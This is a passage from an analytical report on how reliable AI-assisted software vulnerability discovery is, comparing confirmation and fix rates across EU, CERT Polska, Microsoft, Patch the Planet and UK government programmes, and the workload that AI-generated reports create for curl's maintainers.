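The distinction matters because AI reports often get it wrong. Stenberg writes in his slides that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". He describes many of the reports curl receives as technically correct but often wrong about security. He also tracks the share of reports that are vulnerabilities separately from the share that are either vulnerabilities or bugs. A project that published only the second number would look considerably better.

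For example, suppose 50 of the 84 confirmed issues were vulnerabilities and the other 34 were ordinary bugs. The rate for genuine issues of any kind would still be 95%, but the rate for vulnerabilities would be 50 out of 88, or 57%. ENISA and CERT-EU are security bodies and may well have asked maintainers to confirm only vulnerabilities, but this is unclear from the press accounts.

They also don't break the issues down by severity. Eighty-four vulnerabilities would be alarming if each let a stranger take over a server, but routine maintenance if an attacker needed an administrator's password to exploit any of them. Severity also affects whether fixing everything is worthwhile. In ENISA's July consultation, some organisations worried that more frequent patches would interrupt their services more often, so even a correct report about a trivial flaw can lead to disruption for the people who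 run the software.

It is also unclear from the press accounts whether the 84 include the four vulnerabilities that ENISA found with OpenAI's models, so adding the two numbers could count those four twice.

### One rate for several models

A pooled rate can hide large differences between models. Suppose the review had used three models, and maintainers had confirmed all 50 issues they assessed from the first, all 30 from the second, and four of eight from the third. The pooled rate would be 84 out of 88, or about 95%, although the third model's rate was only 50%. The rate for OpenAI's models could likewise be above or well below 95%, and the pooled figure would not show which.

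A separate rate for each model would still need careful interpretation. If maintainers confirmed four of a model's eight reports, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. If two models flagged the same issue, the agencies would also have to decide whether to count it for both, for neither or only for the one that found it first.

Such overlaps were rare in Echo's comparison. Echo gave the same code and search framework to three models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Of the 121 issues that remained after filtering, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. The three models' individual totals add up to 143, so each model found about 48 issues on average, or about 40% of the combined list. If the models in the European review overlapped as little, an organisation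 using only one of them should expect to find far fewer issues than the agencies did, even if that model's confirmation rate was also 95%.

Low overlap is also a clue to how much every model missed. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times.

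In Echo's results, an average pair of models shared about eight issues. If two searches each found 48 issues and had eight in common, a very rough estimate of the total would be about 290, more than twice the 121 that the three models found together. Echo described the 121 as potential issues, and any false positives would probably differ between models, which would make the estimate too high. Blind spots that the models may share would lower it. But all three models found only one issue in common, so it would be surprising if they had found nearly everything.

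Even this rough estimate is impossible for the European review without knowing how much the models' findings overlapped. The 88 assessed issues average about three per project, compared with about 40 per project in Echo's list. The agencies may have reviewed smaller or better-maintained projects, filtered more strictly, or had many reports still awaiting assessment. Echo also didn't have maintainers confirm its issues. The comparison therefore can't establish which search was more thorough, and neither has a known detection rate.

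### Maintainers as judges

Still, 84 confirmations out of 88 is a good result. The maintainers who gave the verdicts know the code better than anyone and were outside the team that ran the tests. They also have less reason to be generous than a company grading its own model's findings, since every issue they confirm makes work for them and shows that their software had a flaw.

Maintainers can misjudge reports. A volunteer short of time might accept a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing about it, which would raise the rate. A manufacturer might resist calling something a vulnerability because of the publicity, which would lower it. Either could account for a few of the verdicts, but the maintainers as a group would have to be very careless to give 84 confirmations to a poor set of reports.

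The 84 confirmed issues are also useful regardless of how many raw findings the agencies started with. Filtering 3,000 findings would have taken the agencies more work, but maintainers would still have learned of 84 real problems in their software. The confirmation rate is a sensible measure for maintainers because they want to know whether a report is likely to waste their time, and only four of the 88 reports in this review did. The false alarms that the agencies discarded beforehand don't affect maintainers, who never saw them.

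OpenAI's conclusion about the value of combining AI tools with human expertise is plausible, and more modest than presenting the 95% as the accuracy of its models. It is also a reason not to read the figure that way, because if human experts removed most of the bad findings, they deserve much of the credit for the 95%.

The published figures don't show whether specialists and AI models work better together than either does alone. To find out, the agencies would need to have specialists search some of the projects without AI, models search them without specialists, and the two search them together, then compare how many genuine vulnerabilities each approach found and how many hours it took. Maintainers would have to judge all the reports without knowing which approach produced them. The press accounts describe no such comparison. On the available evidence, the reports that specialists and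 models produced together were nearly always right, but either might have done almost as well alone.

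## The vulnerabilities ENISA and CERT Polska found and had fixed

OpenAI's post also reports two results that went beyond confirmation by a maintainer. ENISA used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities, CERT Polska used them to help find six, and fixes have been released for all ten. The six from CERT Polska are much better documented, because their CVEs and MikroTik's response are public. That record is more complicated than the short version the press repeated in November.

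### ENISA's four vulnerabilities

Neither EconoTimes nor Zorz gives a product, CVE, severity or date for the four vulnerabilities in EU institutions' software. Advisories may well be public, since software makers usually publish one with a security fix, but an outsider would need at least a product name to find them. The software could be an internet-facing mail server or a small tool for booking meeting rooms, and fixing a flaw in the mail server would normally matter far more.

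It is also unclear how much of the work the models did. EconoTimes writes that ENISA used them "to identify" its four vulnerabilities and that CERT Polska used them "to help find" its six. This may only be a difference in wording, because ENISA's staff must at least have chosen the software and passed on the results.

No public source establishes whether the four are among the 88 issues in the joint review. EconoTimes presents them as examples of completed repairs "alongside the broader testing", which suggests that they came from separate work but doesn't confirm it. If they are among the 88, at least four of the 84 confirmed issues have a fix; otherwise, the press accounts don't report a fix for any of the 84.

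### The six vulnerabilities in RouterOS

RouterOS runs on the routers that connect homes, offices and internet providers to the wider network. An attacker who controls a router is well placed to spy on its owner through the traffic it carries, or to attack other people from the owner's address.

MikroTik released fixed versions on 3 September 2026. In a bulletin that day, *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026), the company called the update important but said most configurations were not at risk. It withheld the CVE numbers at first to give users time to upgrade. Two days later, CERT Polska issued a public warning, *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026).

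The warning gives CVSS severity scores for three of the six vulnerabilities. CVSS is a standard scale from 0 to 10, on which 7 to 8.9 is high and 9 or more is critical. NCSC-NL (2026), the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, lists the same three scores. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* describes the other three as less severe.

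The last column of the table uses the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026), which records when CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added each flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

| CVE | Part of RouterOS | CVSS score in the warning | Complete fix | Added to CISA's catalogue, as of 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
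| CVE-2026-67276 | SSH (remote administration) | 9.2, critical | 3 September | No |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Bandwidth test | 8.8, high | 3 September | 10 September |
| CVE-2026-67278 | Certificate checking | Not given | By 6 October | No |
| CVE-2026-67279 | SSH (remote administration) | Not given | 3 September | 25 September |
| CVE-2026-67281 | WebFig (web interface) | Not given | 3 September | No |
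| CVE-2026-86060 | SSH (remote administration) | 9.2, critical | 3 September | 10 September |

The bulletin and the warning don't give the date CERT Polska reported the flaws to MikroTik, so we can't tell from them how long the company took to produce the fixes. Knowing that would help in judging how well the process worked.

Neither CERT Polska's advisory for the six CVEs nor MikroTik's bulletin mentions AI, so someone counting AI-assisted discoveries from these two pages would miss the six that OpenAI counts. The advisory (CERT Polska, 2026) credits the researcher Sławomir Rozbicki, gives the source of each report as the organisation's "own research", and refers readers to a separate article for how he found the flaws. MikroTik's bulletin credits CERT Polska.

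Only the longer warning names the models. CERT Polska used GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6-sol, which it got through OpenAI's Government and Trust Agency Collaboration programme. Both belong to an earlier generation than the GPT-6 models OpenAI was selling by November, so the Polish results may understate what OpenAI's current models can do.

### Who did what in the Polish work

CERT Polska's researchers first built a lab of MikroTik machines isolated from other networks and wrote rules for safe testing. They also documented the machines for the models and chose which areas of RouterOS to examine. An AI agent then did much of the repetitive work, such as setting up test machines, restoring them after each experiment, and reading technical standards and code. It also wrote scripts to check whether suspected flaws were real.

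For each flaw the agent suspected, the team required confirmation on a real RouterOS system and a repeat on a machine restored to a clean state. It also required negative controls, which are tests that should show nothing if the explanation is right. For example, if a test for a flaw that lets strangers in also "succeeds" on a machine that is switched off, the test is faulty. The team then assessed what an attacker could gain from each flaw.

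CERT Polska writes that the models "significantly accelerated analysis and hypothesis exploration". But it says the most laborious parts of the project were preparing the background material, designing the laboratory, choosing directions, verifying results and weeding out false conclusions. People did most of that work, so an office without such a team should not expect to find six vulnerabilities with the same models.

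The mention of false conclusions also means that some of the agent's suspicions were wrong. The warning doesn't give the number, so there is no Polish equivalent of the 95% confirmation rate. It doesn't give hours of work either, so the time the models saved can't be calculated. CERT Polska's word "significantly" suggests that they saved a lot, but it ran no comparison that would show this.

### The attacks CERT Polska had seen

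According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that MikroTik's fixes blocked "the attacks it had seen", meaning those CERT Polska had observed. These were break-ins on routers in everyday use, which CERT Polska traced back to at least 2 September, the day before the fixes came out. The attackers combined two of the vulnerabilities to take full control of routers whose SSH service was open to the internet, a combination CERT Polska named MikroTrick.

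MikroTik's default settings block SSH from the internet, so the attackers could reach only routers whose owners had opened it. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH reachable on 5 September, according to Help Net Security. The foundation didn't check whether those devices had the flaws. Some owners had probably updated by then, so the number of vulnerable routers was likely lower.

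In CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026), published on 22 September, Rozbicki identifies the two vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-67279 and CVE-2026-86060. The order of events he gives also changes what the "six vulnerabilities" mean. CERT Polska had privately reported several flaws to MikroTik. When the fixed versions appeared, sooner than expected, CERT Polska checked whether they fixed those flaws and noticed a change that none of its reports covered. Using logs that router owners had posted online, it identified CVE-2026-86060 within an hour.

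So attackers were using that vulnerability, and MikroTik had fixed it, before CERT Polska knew what it was. CERT Polska discovered at most five of the six before a fix existed. MikroTik's bulletin describes all six as part of CERT Polska's original report, which doesn't fit this chronology. Rozbicki's account is more likely to be right, because he was describing his own work and had no reason to understate it.

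The sixth vulnerability is also a rare example of what an AI-assisted search can miss. Skilled researchers using strong models had examined RouterOS and reported several flaws, but attackers had a critical one that the researchers hadn't reported. One case doesn't give a detection rate, and the researchers may have missed the flaw because of where they chose to look rather than because of any weakness in the models. CERT Polska warned that it could not rule out further unknown vulnerabilities.

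Even so, the Polish work probably helped to stop the attacks. The attackers needed both vulnerabilities to take over a router, so fixing either one should have stopped them. CVE-2026-67279 was presumably among the flaws that CERT Polska had already reported, in which case MikroTik may already have been working on a fix when the attacks began. But Rozbicki noticed that the new versions checked for specific traces of the attacks, which he took as a sign that the company may have known something about them. MikroTik might therefore have rushed out fixes for both vulnerabilities even without the Polish report.

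Other agencies were less sure which flaws the attackers were using. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cited public reporting that CVE-2026-67276, CVE-2026-67277 and CVE-2026-86060 were under attack. CERT Polska had described the same three in its warning. It said there that attackers were combining two of the six flaws, but it didn't name the two, and some readers may have guessed they were among the three. CISA added CVE-2026-67279 to its catalogue only on 25 September, three days after Rozbicki named it. CISA may have had its own evidence for CVE-2026-67277, but CERT Polska's accounts support attacks on only two of the six.

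CERT Polska's confirmation is equally narrow. It covers only the attacks that combined those two flaws, and the September update did not repair all six.

### From finding to installed fix

The first fix for CVE-2026-67278 was incomplete. Robert Żegleń reported the problem, and MikroTik completed the fix in later versions. On 6 October the company asked everyone who had upgraded in September to upgrade again. All six vulnerabilities had complete fixes by the time OpenAI published its post, but anyone who had installed only the first update would still have had this one.

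Work on a vulnerability can stall at any point between discovery and repair. The finder first has to check that the vulnerability is real. ENISA's *Responsible disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in the agency's own systems, requires anyone reporting a flaw found with AI to include evidence that it is genuine, and does not accept raw output from automated scanners. The maintainer then assesses the report itself. ENISA promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, with a view on whether it is valid, a severity score and an expected resolution date.

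Secrecy matters during this period because a confirmed vulnerability without a fix is useful mainly to attackers. CERT Polska's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) policy* asks researchers to contact the software's maker before disclosing the flaw publicly or reporting it to CERT Polska. The maker writes a fix, tests that it works without breaking anything else, and releases it. Ideally, the finder publishes at the same time. CERT Polska had planned to do so with RouterOS, but MikroTik's early release disrupted that plan.

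Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Within two days of MikroTik's release, people had worked out some of the flaws this way, so CERT Polska published its own warning earlier than planned. The warning left out details that would make attacks easier to automate.

Suppose 100,000 routers have a flaw that attackers don't know about, and owners install the fix on 60,000 of them within a month. Those 60,000 are safer, but the other 40,000 may be in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

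MikroTik tried to shorten this period by sending its first phone alert to everyone with its app. Many organisations are slow to install even critical updates. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). Neither MikroTik's bulletin nor CERT Polska's warning gives the number of routers that received the September update.

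Some owners installed the update after attackers had already taken over their routers. The update closed the way in but may not have removed everything the attackers had left behind. The new versions of MikroTik's software search for known traces of a break-in and mark any router where they find them. CERT Polska cautioned that a router without the mark could still have been compromised, and advised owners to check for unfamiliar accounts and settings.

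A released fix is still stronger evidence of benefit than a confirmed report, because users remain exposed to a confirmed vulnerability until they install a working fix. A fix also shows that the maintainer took the report seriously enough to write, test and release a change, which takes far more effort than confirming the report. Outsiders can also check a fix for themselves, as Żegleń's report shows.

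How much harm a fix prevents depends on whether anyone would have exploited the flaw, which we can usually only guess. For ENISA's four vulnerabilities, we would be guessing about unnamed software. Attackers had already used two of the six RouterOS vulnerabilities to take over routers, so fixing those two blocked a method they were using at the time.

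## How many AI findings survive checking in three other programmes

CERT Polska discarded some of the possible flaws its AI agent flagged but didn't publish how many, and press accounts of the EU review start counting at the 88 issues that maintainers assessed. Three other programmes show more of what happens between an AI system flagging an issue and a maintainer fixing it. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot on six open-source projects, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits are working through dozens more, and the British government spent a month searching its own code. These programmes start and stop counting at different points, so similar figures often count different things.

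### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, Microsoft and GitHub searched six of these projects with Microsoft's AI and sent the maintainers private reports. Wolf and Cochran published the results on 17 November, the same day as OpenAI's post about NATO.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how thousands of raw findings became 99 reports. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out how to fix it. The checking took about two days per project on average.

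The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Software related to them gets more than 20 billion downloads a month. All six came from the projects that GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supports, so their maintainers already had a connection with the company and may have answered its reports more readily than a stranger's.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most about 5% of the raw findings became reports. As in Echo's comparison, the remaining share is not an error rate, because many of the removed findings may have been duplicates. If 2,700 of 3,000 raw findings were duplicates, 99 of the remaining 300, or a third, became reports. If only 300 were duplicates, the share would be less than 4%. 商傳媒 doesn't give the number of findings left after GitHub removed the duplicates, so repetition can't be separated from error.

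The time the researchers spent suggests that they saw far fewer than 2,000 findings because the earlier steps had removed most of them. They spent two days on each of six projects, or 12 days in total. If one researcher worked on each project, that is about 96 hours, which allows roughly an hour per report but less than three minutes for each of 2,000 findings. If all seven worked on every project, it is 672 hours, which allows nearly seven hours per report but only 20 minutes per finding.

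By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, or 56%. This is effectively a minimum for the confirmation rate, since maintainers rarely fix a problem they don't think is real. They may have confirmed the other 44 without fixing them yet, rejected them, or not read them, so the final rate could be anywhere from 56% to 100%. A rate near the top of that range would not be surprising after so much checking, but 商傳媒 doesn't report how many were rejected.

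Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached a released version. The other 41 were in the projects' code but not yet in the version that most people download. The pilot's fix rate is 56% if "fixed" means that the maintainers have repaired the code, or 14% if it means that ordinary users can install the repair.

Microsoft has also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and on Android phones. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) counts 33 CVEs and 38 fixes that maintainers accepted into the kernel's code. At least 64% of the 59 reports led to a fix. The kernel's developers assign CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security, so not all 33 are necessarily serious. Some clearly were, because the researchers demonstrated eight ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a machine.

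Microsoft published less about checking when it introduced MDASH. It credited the tool with finding 16 CVEs in Microsoft software, which it patched in April and May. But it gave neither a false-positive rate nor the number of candidate findings behind the 16, as iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* pointed out. Microsoft also maintains the software, so it was judging its own tool's findings.

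Microsoft did report one test with a known number of flaws. It ran MDASH on a driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) containing 21 planted vulnerabilities, and the tool found all 21 with no false positives. With only 21 flaws, the Wilson formula used earlier for the EU review puts the underlying detection rate at 85% or more. Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, which suggests that a good candidate can find its flaws in a reasonable time. Flaws that have survived years of review in a project like ImageMagick may be much harder to find.

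Like OpenAI, Microsoft had a product to promote, since it announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, alongside the pilot's results. But the maintainers who fixed the 55 vulnerabilities were not Microsoft employees testing their own company's product, so the pilot is better evidence than the 16 CVEs in Microsoft's software.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a much larger programme on 22 June, as part of Daybreak. OpenAI runs it with Trail of Bits and partners with two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif. According to the programme's website, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, an engineer spends a full week on each selected project, looking for bugs, checking them and writing fixes.

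OpenAI supplies the models, six months of ChatGPT Pro for selected maintainers, and credits that projects can spend on their own AI use. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase. Neither company said in its launch post who pays the engineers, so it is unclear how much of the programme OpenAI funds in cash.

The engineers began with GPT-5.5-Cyber and the tool Codex Security, and newer models have since come into use. In October, OpenAI reported in its *Patch the Planet* update on critical vulnerabilities that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. If two programmes each count a flaw like that, adding their totals will count it twice.

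Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, compared each finding with the project's own documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI considers this step essential because its models, though good at finding vulnerabilities, "also produce a high volume of false positives". Neither company gives a figure. The programme's published counts therefore include only findings that remained after filtering, as does the count of 99 reports in the MDASH pilot.

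How many findings survive also depends on the project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software, as "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. When a project documents what it does and doesn't count as a vulnerability, a human or AI checker can compare findings against those criteria. The same model could therefore have a lower false-positive rate on PyCA's code than on equally good code without such documentation.

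In its first week, the programme covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits filed 51 public issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), and maintainers merged 37 patches. These counts are too low because several projects take security reports privately, and most of those reports were left out. But they are also too high as a measure of security findings, because the merged patches included new tests, security tooling and features that maintainers had long wanted. The firm wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes".

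A public dashboard now keeps a running count. These are its figures for two dates a week apart.

| Stage | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reported + confirmed", awaiting a patch | 1,357 | 1,376 |
| Patch written but not yet merged | 213 | 207 |
| Patch merged | 466 | 472 |
| Total reported | 2,036 | 2,055 |
| Codebases under review | 70 | 72 |

The first three rows add up exactly to the total, so each report appears in only one of them. A report leaves the "reported + confirmed" row when someone writes a patch for it, so the 1,376 reports in that row are only the confirmed ones without a patch. Dividing 1,376 by the total of 2,055 gives 67%, but this is not the share that maintainers confirmed and is not comparable to the 95% in the EU review. If engineers wrote patches for 500 more of these reports, the 67% would fall to 43% even if no maintainer changed a verdict.

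Treating all 2,055 as confirmed would be just as wrong. Trail of Bits noted on the dashboard in October that the total includes reports closed during triage, when someone sorts reports by validity and urgency. The three stages add up to the total, so the closed reports must be in one of them, most likely the first, because closed reports rarely get a patch. The row labelled "reported + confirmed" therefore probably includes some rejected or duplicate reports.

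The label also does not show who confirmed the issues. Trail of Bits engineers had already judged each issue to be real before sending it, so "confirmed" may refer to their judgement and not the maintainer's. OpenAI uses the word that way elsewhere in its June post, where its own researchers "confirmed 34 vulnerabilities" in the operating system FreeBSD. In the EU review, the maintainers themselves confirmed the issues.

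The count of merged patches is the most reliable number on the dashboard, because a maintainer had to accept each one. By 5 November, merged patches covered 472 of the 2,055 reports, or 23%. Maintainers had merged 70% of the 679 patches written, so most of the unfixed reports had no patch yet. In the week between the two counts, the number of reports rose by 19, while the number with a patch stayed at 679. Maintainers merged six patches that week, compared with an average of more than 20 a week since June.

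Nine comments from maintainers appear on the programme's website. One wrote that the findings "were all correct" and that the patches needed only minor tweaks, and another reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days. These comments suggest the reports are good for at least some projects, but Trail of Bits chose which comments to print. Counts of accepted and rejected reports would be more convincing, and the firm presumably has them.

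### The British government's hackathons

For a month in 2026, teams from nine British government organisations used frontier AI models to search the government's published code in weekly hackathons. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between a government department and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, led the hackathons. Specialists from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, helped. The centre's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, reports 407 findings.

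The centre let each team build its own tools, so the amount of checking varied. In one team, AI stages challenged each other's conclusions, and a person then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team used AI for its final sorting stage, and the case study doesn't describe a separate human check of that team's results. The 407 findings therefore probably include some that a person verified and some that only a model did. The figure is also unlikely to be the raw total, because the centre warns that AI agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

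The organisations already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had other safeguards in place against them. In one case, an AI agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. Other findings were new and could have exposed data or let an attacker run commands on government systems. The case study doesn't give a number for either group.

According to the centre, departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. They gave priority to critical and high-risk problems that they judged exploitable. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* goes further, opening with the claim that the government "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The case study supports hundreds of findings, but it doesn't give the number patched or the number that were critical.

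The month's tokens cost £13,000, which Infosecurity Magazine converts to $17,467. That is about £32 per finding and £1,400 per organisation. The earlier estimates for NATO's peak month, from $138,000 to $4.2 million, are 8 to 240 times the British total. The two bills covered different work, since NATO may have spent many of its tokens on monitoring networks. Still, the British programme produced hundreds of findings with a fairly small token bill, so a large bill does not prove that a programme found many flaws.

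The £32 excludes staff time. If each finding took two hours to check at a staff cost of £40 an hour, checking all 407 would cost about £32,600, two and a half times as much as the tokens. The two hours and the £40 rate are invented, but the centre's own advice also suggests that checking takes substantial staff time. The centre calls triage essential and warns that weak review "dumps the load onto stretched security teams". Fixing the problems would be an additional cost.

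The centre also concluded that the choice of model matters less than how teams use it, because many models scan code about equally well when the surrounding system is good. This is compatible with Echo's comparison, in which three models mostly found different issues, because models can find similar numbers of problems without finding the same ones.

Two features of the hackathons limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The teams searched code that the government had published after what the centre calls extensive scrutiny, so its private code could contain more flaws or different ones. The people judging the findings also worked for the government that ran the experiment. They knew the systems well, which should have made their judgements accurate, but they were not as independent as the outside maintainers in the EU review.

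The centre plans a second phase with more departments, more models and private code. If it publishes how many findings each department rejected, that phase could produce the confirmation rate missing from the first.

### The programmes stage by stage

The table places these programmes beside the EU review. A blank cell means the accounts discussed above give no number for that stage. The British findings are in the "Reports" column as the nearest fit, since most had probably gone through some checking.

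| Programme and date of count | Raw findings | Reports | Assessed | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU review, November 2026 | | | 88 | 84 | |
| MDASH pilot, 15 November | Thousands | 99 | | | 55, with 14 in released versions |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel, 11 November | | 59 | | | 38 |
| Patch the Planet, 5 November | | 2,055 | | | 472 |
| UK hackathons, by June | | 407 | | | All critical weaknesses; no number given |

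No row is complete. Only the EU review has a count of maintainers' verdicts, and it has no count of fixes. Only the MDASH pilot has any indication of the raw total, and so gives a rough idea of how much the filtering removed. The agencies in the EU review used several other models and may have filtered very differently, so the MDASH reduction is not evidence that thousands of raw findings lay behind the 88.

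The share of reports with a fix is 64% for the Linux work, 56% for the MDASH pilot and 23% for Patch the Planet. This ranking depends on the number of reports as well as their quality. Patch the Planet sent about 29 reports per codebase and the MDASH pilot about 17 per project. Maintainers merged nearly seven fixes per codebase in Patch the Planet and made about nine per project in the MDASH pilot, a much smaller gap than the one between the two percentages. A programme that sends more reports than a project can handle will have a low fix rate for a while, even if every report is right.

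The 23% is also compatible with a confirmation rate as high as the EU review's. If maintainers had assessed only 500 of Patch the Planet's 2,055 reports, confirmed 475 and merged fixes for 472, the confirmation rate would be 95% and the dashboard would still show 472 merged patches.

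## What correct reports in large numbers demand of maintainers

A programme can send correct reports faster than maintainers can deal with them. This has been happening to curl, the data-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg leads. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. No company owns the project, and its security team had seven members when he described its work in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). He has written for years about the reports the team receives, including the AI-written nonsense and the good reports that replaced it.

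### How good reports replaced false ones

Until the end of January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% from the start of 2025. Generative AI had made it easy to write a convincing report of a vulnerability that didn't exist. One report in Stenberg's slides described a function that doesn't exist, a crash that doesn't happen and a debugging session that never took place. Maintainers call such reports "slop".

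The curl team stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move was a mistake, and on 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

The reports that followed were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were vulnerabilities. Nearly all the senders now used AI, and they were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025.

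Ending the payments may have put off people who sent guesses, but it probably wasn't the main cause. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg apparently replied from his account, bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll he ran, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and a change in curl's own rules can't explain what happened in those projects.

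Reports to curl rose in both quality and number. In September 2025 the team was getting three or four a week, of which fewer than 5% were vulnerabilities, or at most about one vulnerability every six weeks. By late May 2026 it was getting more than one report a day, as Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026). If 15% to 16% of those were vulnerabilities, that is about one vulnerability a week. Reports that weren't vulnerabilities also increased, from about three a week to six.

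In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he projected at least 60. By the autumn, he counted 81 that the team had confirmed during the year.

The flow of reports has been uneven. It was low in August, after the team had refused all vulnerability reports for a month. The team also received another fabricated report in August, which Stenberg took as a sign that the slop era had "not entirely passed", as he wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 14 August 2026. About ten reports arrived each day for several days in October, according to his email of 24 October 2026.

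### One batch of reports with two confirmation rates

On 5 November 2026 the curl team received an automated email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The team had asked to join. The email listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, and another 23 findings classed as ordinary bugs.

The team had assessed all 45 by 18 November, when Stenberg published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was wrong.

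| What counts as genuine | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities only | 5 of 45 | 11% |
| Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs | 41 of 45 | 91% |

Both rates are correct. The first would make the batch look like a failure. The second, 41 out of 45, is close to the 95% in the EU review, and with so few reports the difference could easily be chance (the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%). If the 88 issues in the EU review had split as curl's did, about 10 would be vulnerabilities and 70 ordinary bugs.

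There is no particular reason to think they split that way. People have searched curl's code for decades, so vulnerabilities may make up a small share of its remaining bugs. Another project's maintainers might also have accepted some of the 36 as vulnerabilities. But the batch shows how much can depend on a definition that the press accounts of the EU review don't specify.

It also shows that the AI often mistook other problems for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system had tried to separate vulnerabilities from bugs, since it listed 23 findings separately as bugs. Of the 45 findings it reported as vulnerabilities, 41 were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes this weakness with security context in his slides. The 23 findings labelled as bugs could include some vulnerabilities, but the team hadn't yet analysed them when he wrote.

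The gap between the two rates was smaller for curl's reports in general. Stenberg said that about 43% of them were "just a bug" earlier in 2026. If that figure and the 15% to 16% that were vulnerabilities cover roughly the same reports, nearly 60% identified a real problem of some kind.

In October 2025, by contrast, the team finished reviewing 809 potential issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and found about 15% worth fixing (Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025 doesn't separate vulnerabilities from bugs). Better AI probably explains some of the rise from 15% to 91% in a year, but the 809 may also have been filtered less than the 45.

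### Hours to days for each report

Each report needs hours or days of assessment, which several members of the curl team usually share. They have to reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could use it, and discuss it with the sender. Good reports are long and detailed, and nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

Maintainers assessed 88 reports in the EU review. The table shows how much work that many reports would require under three assumptions about the time each one takes, with one person per report and a 40-hour week.

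| Time per report | Total for 88 reports | Weeks of full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 264 hours | 6.6 |
| 8 hours | 704 hours | 17.6 |
| 16 hours | 1,408 hours | 35.2 |

If two people looked at each report, the totals would double. In the EU review, up to 27 projects shared the work, so at eight hours a report the average project would have spent about 26 hours, or a little over three working days. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend learning about three real problems. If one project received all 88 reports, they would take up one team member's full working time for four months.

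A higher confirmation rate can increase the total. Suppose a genuine report takes eight hours to assess and a false one takes an hour. A batch of 88 reports with only four genuine ones would take 116 hours, and a batch with 84 genuine ones would take 676. The accurate batch is a much better use of time, at about 8 hours for each genuine problem instead of 29, but it is still nearly six times as much work. (Some false reports take far longer than an hour to disprove, which would narrow the gap.)

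The cost of searching code has fallen much more than the cost of assessing the findings. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security products and chose the example, but even at five minutes per finding, checking would have cost over $21,000.

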